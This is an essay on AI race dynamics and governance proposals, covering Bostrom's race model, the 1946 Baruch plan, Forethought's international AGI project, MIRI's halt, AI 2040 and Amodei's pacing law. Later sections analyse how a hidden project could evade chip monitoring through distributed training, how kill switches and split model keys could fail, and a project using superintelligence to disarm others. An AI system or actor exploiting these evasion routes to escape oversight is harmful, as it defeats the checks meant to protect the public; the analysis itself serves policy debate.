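Armstrong and his colleagues also concluded, to their surprise, that information increases the danger. When nobody knows who is ahead, every team has a fair chance of winning safely and less reason to take risks. A team that knows it is weak can win only by neglecting safety. Bostrom takes this as a reason to think that openness about capabilities could make a race more dangerous. The table supports him only in part. The danger is lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities, but a company can hardly avoid knowing how good its own models are. Once it does, publishing everyone's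 capabilities reduces the danger in all four rows, because a team that can see it is well ahead knows it can be careful and still win.

The last row represents the best reply in defense of openness. Bostrom suggests that developers who expect to share fully in the benefits even if they lose the race have less reason to put speed before safety, which in the model means less enmity. If openness halves the enmity as well as the spread, the chance of disaster with full information returns to 42%, its level before the race tightened. With only private information, it falls slightly, from 78% to 73%.

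The model makes several simplifications that could change the answer. It assumes that any added safety slows a team down, although customers may also prefer a product that does what they ask. It also assumes that there is a single winner and a single moment of danger, and that the teams know how safe their systems are. Bostrom thinks developers can easily deceive themselves about this safety, because they get much clearer feedback about what a system can do than about whether it is safe. Outsiders can correct such mistakes only if they have access to the system. They may also care more about safety than the developer does, since they share the danger but not the profits.

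A secret project with a comfortable lead has time to be careful, but nobody outside can tell whether it is using that time. Bostrom therefore treats different kinds of openness separately. Sharing safety techniques and goals looks good on almost any view, while sharing code and research makes the race closer. Whether a closer race is acceptable depends partly on whose interests count. Someone who gives priority to people alive today has a strong reason to want powerful AI sooner, because nearly 1% of them die each year, and may accept a closer race to get it. Someone who gives equal weight to all future generations would consider a disaster much worse than a few years' delay.

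## Plans for a cooperative lead in advanced AI

An open project can't give careful developers the lead they need to slow down safely, and a secretive company may waste such a lead or use it against others. Several groups have therefore proposed that governments or companies share a lead, or agree that nobody should have one.

Any such plan has to settle who contributes, what to withhold from outsiders, how members would detect cheating, and how far ahead they need to be. The US government faced the same questions about atomic bombs in 1946.

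### An authority that stays ahead

In March 1946 a group of advisers, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant able to make material for a bomb. The proposal became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after the two officials who led the effort. Countries would still have been allowed to do less dangerous work themselves, such as research with small reactors.

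The advisers considered leaving the plants to individual countries and sending inspectors, but thought this would fail. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can look much like one that makes material for bombs, so an inspector would have to judge its owner's intentions. If no country may own such a plant, finding one is enough to prove a violation. The authority would also do its own research, even on explosives, because inspectors who had fallen behind might not recognise a new way to make a bomb, and good scientists would not want to work only as policemen.

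A country could still seize the plants on its own territory. The advisers wanted to spread the plants around the world so that a seizure would be an obvious warning and the other countries would have plants of their own. The country that broke the agreement would still have to turn its material into bombs, so it would gain a short lead at most.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a changed version to the United Nations that June. He added that violators would be punished swiftly, with no country able to veto the punishment, and that the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted to ban and destroy the bombs first. It also refused to give up its veto and was secretly building a bomb. In December ten of the twelve countries on the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and it never took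 effect.

Stalin might well have rejected the original version too, because both versions asked the country that was behind to stop first and trust the leader to give up its advantage later.

An AI authority could copy most of this design, but not the warning it gives. Whoever seizes uranium still has to make a bomb from it, but a seized data centre may contain a finished model that they can use the same day.

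### Members-only projects

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a coalition of mostly democratic countries. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which the chip industry depends on. China could join later. Taiwan could also join later, but not as a founder, because its presence might keep China out.

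The members would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times as large as companies would otherwise attempt, and hire one or more AI companies to carry them out. They would also agree not to train large models elsewhere without the project's approval. The limit would start at 10²⁷ operations, about 16 times Epoch AI's rough estimate for GPT-5.

Outside countries that respect the limit would get cheap but restricted access to the models, a share of the profits and a promise that nobody will use AI to violate their sovereignty. Those that don't would lose all trade in AI. Forethought wants outside countries to gain from the arrangement so that they have less reason to steal the model or race against the project.

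The proposal borrows its structure from Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States could have built the network alone, but wanted to win over other countries during the Cold War. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Intelsat gave its members free access to all its inventions and technical data. It reached every continent by 1969, five years after its founding, and kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communication for more than a decade. The Soviet Union started a rival organisation in 1971, but it stayed small.

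Intelsat shows that a members-only commons can stay ahead in an important technology. But the United States already had a large technical lead, and European countries accepted its terms after realising that they couldn't build a competing system. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimates that American AI companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China.

Other proposals would leave AI development to separate companies but restrict who gets chips. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) models his proposal on President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which offered to share the peaceful uses of nuclear technology. Under his plan, the United States and its allies would regulate AI at home, share its benefits, and use their control of the chip supply to stop others from undercutting the rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*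 (2025) suggests a treaty barring countries without certified AI regulation from importing advanced chips.

A chip treaty, unlike a licence on published code, lets its members withhold something outsiders will keep needing, because each generation of AI needs more chips and only a few factories can make them.

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes sharing ownership instead. One or more companies would build AGI under government rules, and people and governments around the world could buy their shares. The plan needs no new international organisation and uses property rights that courts already know how to enforce. It might also make a race safer by reducing enmity, since a country that owns part of the winner should mind losing less. The plan depends heavily on whether the winner's government would keep paying foreign shareholders once the shares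 were worth more than most countries, so Bostrom includes protection against expropriation.

### Stopping everyone

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, thinks nobody is ready to build superintelligence, meaning AI better than the best people at everything. Its governance team has drafted an agreement, probably led by the United States and China, to stop AI from becoming more capable until people know how to build superintelligence safely. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) explains why countries might sign.

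Treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons let a few countries keep theirs. MIRI's proposed agreement would apply even to superpowers and large companies, and would cover research as well as finished systems. A country or company that cheated would therefore have to hide years of experiments and the final training run. Nobody would need to be ahead, as long as the others discovered the cheating in time.

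Such an agreement would be expensive for the countries with the most advanced AI. MIRI compares it to a wartime coalition, in which rivals put up with each other because they fear something else more. Britain and the United States fought alongside the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany. At its peak, the war cost the United States more than 40% of its yearly output, and MIRI expects a halt to cost far less.

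The comparison shows that enemies can cooperate against a common enemy, but in those wars they could see its army. Many governments and companies think superintelligence would make them rich and powerful, so they may not regard it as a common enemy. MIRI concedes that the threat isn't clear yet and hopes it will become clear in time for governments to act.

### Opening the laboratories to each other

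The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes how the United States and China could slow AI development together. The project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, earlier estimated how short a decisive lead could be. The scenario is a recommendation rather than a forecast. In it, a deal between the two governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The two governments start by taking joint control of the supply of new AI chips and locating the existing ones. All the chips then go into data centres that both countries can inspect. Existing companies continue to train and sell models there, below a capability limit that the two governments raise together. Around the mid-2030s, the governments pause development at AI about as capable as the best human experts and use it to work out how to make superintelligence safe. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*,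 the deal's first two principles are to buy time and to make all AI research transparent.

China has good reason to accept, according to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the scenario, because it shares some of the American worries and, being behind, would gain from a tie. The Baruch Plan, by contrast, would have left the country that was behind at a disadvantage until the end. The United States would be harder to persuade, since its companies would have to reveal secrets worth a great deal of money and its government would have to give up most of its lead.

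In the scenario, nothing important happens in the United States before the deal with China. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that he might regret this choice. He now thinks serious American rules would probably come first and would make it easier to persuade China.

### A speed limit for the leaders

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines an American law to slow down the leading AI companies. Amodei rejects a halt, which he thinks is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

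Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter article, summarises the law's five parts:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training an advanced model or using one internally.
2. The government or licensed outsiders test the models, and can block both training and release.
3. Outside evaluators work inside the companies with the same access as employees, as bank supervisors sometimes do.
4. A company waits before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.
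5. Companies can't pass certain levels of capability until their safety and security have improved to match.

The third part is how to detect cheating. An employee might see a company use its newest model in the wrong month, which its published results can't show.

Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has started with 14 days, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports, and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly short. He supposes that six more generations of models lie between the start of rapid self-improvement and an extremely capable AI. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the extra "year or two"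 that Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thought would greatly reduce the danger.

Both totals are too generous, because a company can keep doing research with its older models while it waits.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leaders shape the rules to keep competitors out. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while the makers of many small custom models can't. If testing and evaluators cost $50 million a year, that would be 0.1% of annual sales for a company that sells $50 billion, but half for a developer that sells $100 million.

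The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so it wouldn't cover most of the small models that worry Sacks. An open-weight developer would also be exempt until it caught up. It would then have to pay the same fixed costs with much less income, and a government would probably demand more evidence from it, because nobody can withdraw open weights after release.

A company in the lead also has an interest in rules that slow its followers. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race is dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning it and asks whether the industry should police itself. Amodei's answer is to make the rules law. VandeHei and Allen reported that, eleven weeks after his first essay, the companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but there were no new laws.

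### A public model for everyone

A government could pay for AI that everyone may use. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model with open data, code and parameters. Training its largest version took about as much compute as Epoch AI estimates Kimi K2.5 took, yet Apertus was well behind the best open-weight models of the time. Public compute evidently can't replace the methods and data that companies keep private.

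Public money for this kind of work is still modest. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and the chip company Nvidia promised $152 million to a project led by the Allen Institute for AI, the maker of Olmo. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost about $1 trillion by the end of the decade.

A public model that anyone can copy gives nobody a lead, and there is no rule for a defector to break. Like other open models, it would still make users less dependent on closed companies and let outside researchers study every part of it. A government could also help the commons keep a lead by offering free compute only to developers who publish their methods.

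### What more compute can buy

The plans differ greatly in how far ahead somebody has to be.

| Plan | Who contributes | What outsiders can't have | How others notice cheating | Lead it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic authority (1946) | All countries | Their own uranium mines and plants | Any national plant breaks the rules | Enough time to respond to a seizure |
| Intelsat-style project | The US and its allies | Control of the best models | Oversight of large training runs | A few months at a time |
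| Worldwide halt | All major powers | More capable AI, which members can't have either | Monitoring of chips and research | None |
| AI 2040 | The US and China, then others | Chips that nobody inspects | Shared data centres and open research | More than ten years over any hidden project |
| Amodei's law | Leading American companies | Advanced chips, in China's case | Evaluators inside the companies | Enough for an extra year or two |
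| Public open AI | Taxpayers | Nothing | There is nothing to cheat on | None |

Invented numbers can illustrate how a lead depends on compute and secrecy. A coalition has 7 units of compute a year, a defector has 3, and building a very powerful system takes 12. The defector uses all its compute to build the system and needs four years. The coalition uses 40% of its compute for safety, which leaves 4.2 units a year for building, and still finishes in 2.9 years.

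Then the coalition's researchers discover a shortcut that halves the compute needed but makes the system much harder to check. The coalition decides not to use the shortcut, but the defector copies it, needs only 6 units, and finishes in two years. To be ready by then, the coalition must put 6 of its 7 yearly units into building the system, which leaves 14% for safety.

The result depends on who uses the new method. The table assumes that the method is available from the start and that the coalition devotes as much as it can to safety without finishing after the defector.

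| Who uses the method | Defector finishes after | Most the coalition can spend on safety | Total spent on safety by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4 years | 57% | 16 units |
| Only the coalition | 4 years | 79% | 22 units |
| Both | 2 years | 57% | 8 units |
| Only the defector | 2 years | 14% | 2 units |

If both sides use the method, the coalition can still spend 57% of its compute on safety, because it has more than twice as much compute as the defector. But it has to finish in half the time, so it does half as much safety work. A coalition that publishes everything can therefore stay ahead and still lose much of the safety work that its lead was meant to allow.

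Secrecy matters most for methods that a careful developer would refuse to use. These methods are also the hardest for an open project to keep secret, because its members need to discuss them to see why they are dangerous.

Taking away the defector's chips can make up for a lost secret. If the defector in the last row had 1.5 units of compute a year instead of 3, it would need four years even with the shortcut, and the coalition could again spend 57% on safety. Anthropic similarly argues that the United States and its allies might gain a 12-to-24-month lead over China if they stopped both evasion of chip export controls and distillation of American models.

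AI 2040 gives up almost all secrecy, so it relies on controlling compute. That is reasonable if chips are easier to track than ideas.

### Can anyone count the chips?

A few companies design advanced AI chips, and a few factories make them. Most existing chips are in data centres that use as much power as a small city, and sales records should help to find the others. The AI Futures Project estimates from these facts that the United States and China could locate 98.5% of existing chips, but nobody has tested that figure.

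The record of export controls is less encouraging. In 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide because nobody tracks chips after they are sold. In December 2025, American prosecutors accused one network of exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's chips. A deal between the American and Chinese governments would be easier to enforce, since China would help look for the chips, but either government could hide some.

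Even 1.5% is a lot. If the world had 20 million advanced chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, the missing 1.5% would be 300,000 chips, about as many as are smuggled in two years at the middle estimate. Together they could complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations, the limit in Forethought's plan, in a little over three months.

One such run wouldn't put the cheat ahead, because everyone else would have about 65 times as much compute. *Introducing Plan A* reports the planners' calculation that a hidden project of this size would need more than ten years to reach a decisive advantage. The deal therefore has to achieve its purpose within about a decade.

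That estimate depends on how quickly AI methods improve. In the illustration, a hidden project with 1.5% of the total has 0.15 units of compute a year and needs 80 years to reach 12. If methods improve so that each unit does twice as much every year, it finishes in the seventh year. Open research is therefore risky for AI 2040, because the hidden project can read every improvement. The plan is meant to get most of its progress from larger training runs, which the hidden project can't copy.

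Inspectors also can't rely on finding one enormous building, because a developer can spread training across many sites. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on up to 112 chips across three continents. Each group of machines trained separately for a while before the groups combined their results, which meant exchanging several hundred times less data than usual. The run used about one hundredth as much compute as Kimi K2.5, so it was far from the frontier, but a government could use the same approach to divide 300,000 chips among 300 sites. Each site would use about as much electricity as a thousand American homes, which is easy to hide in an industrial area.

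Training spread across many sites is a more immediate problem for a worldwide halt. MIRI's draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of Forethought's limit, so inspectors would have to watch more machines. Prime Intellect's run used only about a sixteenth of MIRI's limit.

Inspectors must also find out what the chips they can see are doing, without learning the owner's secrets. In 2025 Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND described six largely separate ways to check. One uses security features inside the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. Anyone cheating would have to defeat several of these at once. But nobody had yet built or seriously tested much of the equipment, and *Introducing Plan A* predicts that the monitoring technology its plan requires will take another one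 or two years.

In the meantime, the most useful of these checks may be the people who work on a project. A secret project with 300,000 chips needs engineers, electricians and managers, any of whom might reveal it. It would be more likely to stay hidden in a country where whistleblowers go to prison, or if AI systems did most of the work.

### When a member defects

Members of a coalition can do more damage than outsiders, because they have some of its compute and know its methods. Suppose a member with 3 of the coalition's 7 units leaves and joins the defector. The defector then has 6 units a year and finishes in two years, while the coalition has 4 and needs three years even if it devotes nothing to safety.

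Forethought worries most about the United States, which would have 52% of the votes and half of the project's compute. Its plan includes safeguards against an American takeover. The other half of the compute would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that can shut down the data centres. The project would also encrypt the finished model and give each founder a part of it. Nobody could unlock the model unless two-thirds of the nine founders agreed, so the United States would need at least five of the others.

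These safeguards serve the same purpose as the scattered uranium plants, but they might fail when they are needed. Chips need a model's unlocked parameters to run it, so a country that seizes a data centre while the model is running may not need the other parts. Soldiers could also disconnect the switches. A founder that can shut everything down alone can threaten to do so whenever it loses a vote. Forethought suggests splitting up the model only "if technically feasible".

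A larger coalition also has more members who could leak its secrets. If each of the nine founders has a 5% chance per year of leaking the model or its methods, the chance that at least one does is 37% in one year and 84% over four. New members therefore have to bring enough compute, money or talent to make up for the added risk.

A member may also leave when its government changes its mind. As MIRI notes, coalitions last only as long as the threat that created them. China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to resist Japan and resumed it soon after Japan's defeat. Arms control has a mixed record. The treaties that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons worked for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in the last one in 2023, and that treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted only a few years before the United States left it.

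AI 2040 reduces the temptation to leave by letting both countries benefit from the same models. If one left, the other would know its methods and how many chips it had, so neither could expect much of a head start. Members of the Intelsat-style project would have fewer alternatives if the United States took control, because most would have stopped training their own large models.

### Who controls the coalition?

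A coalition that keeps its lead might abuse it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* speculates that the first project to build superintelligence could automate nearly the whole economy, quickly raise an army, disarm every other country without bloodshed, and prevent anyone else from building a similar system. The project might give power back to others, but nobody could force it to.

Forethought thinks a group of democracies is less likely than a single country to set up a dictatorship, because each member fears the others and will insist on checks, and most of their leaders are unlikely to want a dictatorship at the same time. The plan also rules out training the AI to be loyal to one country or person.

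The project's voting rules protect the founders better than everyone else. The United States could pass ordinary decisions alone. For major ones, such as when to release a model, it would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of most other founders. Together the nine founders would have 67% of the shares, just enough to pass major decisions even if all the other members objected. The members would also decide which outsiders are in good standing, much as GISAID wrote the rules for its virus data and judged who had broken them. But GISAID could only suspend a scientist's access, while the project could cut a whole country off from advanced AI.

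AI 2040 has a similar problem, but with two leaders instead of one. Other countries would get data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth, but hardly any say. The United States and China would watch each other closely, and the openness of their research would make it harder for a company or government to give an AI secret loyalties. But neither safeguard would stop the two countries from agreeing on something that everyone else opposed.

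Under a halt, nobody would have a superintelligence to abuse. But someone must be strong enough to stop a country that refuses to comply, and the strongest countries would probably decide when the halt ends.

Forethought's treaty would be temporary. Its members would have to negotiate a permanent one within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat successfully replaced its temporary agreement with a permanent one. The United States held 60% of the votes at first, and the new agreement in 1973 limited its share to 40%. But the United States still needed other countries to build ground stations or let American companies build them. A country that controlled an AI able to do nearly all work might not need its partners for anything, so those partners would have to secure their rights before the AI was finished.
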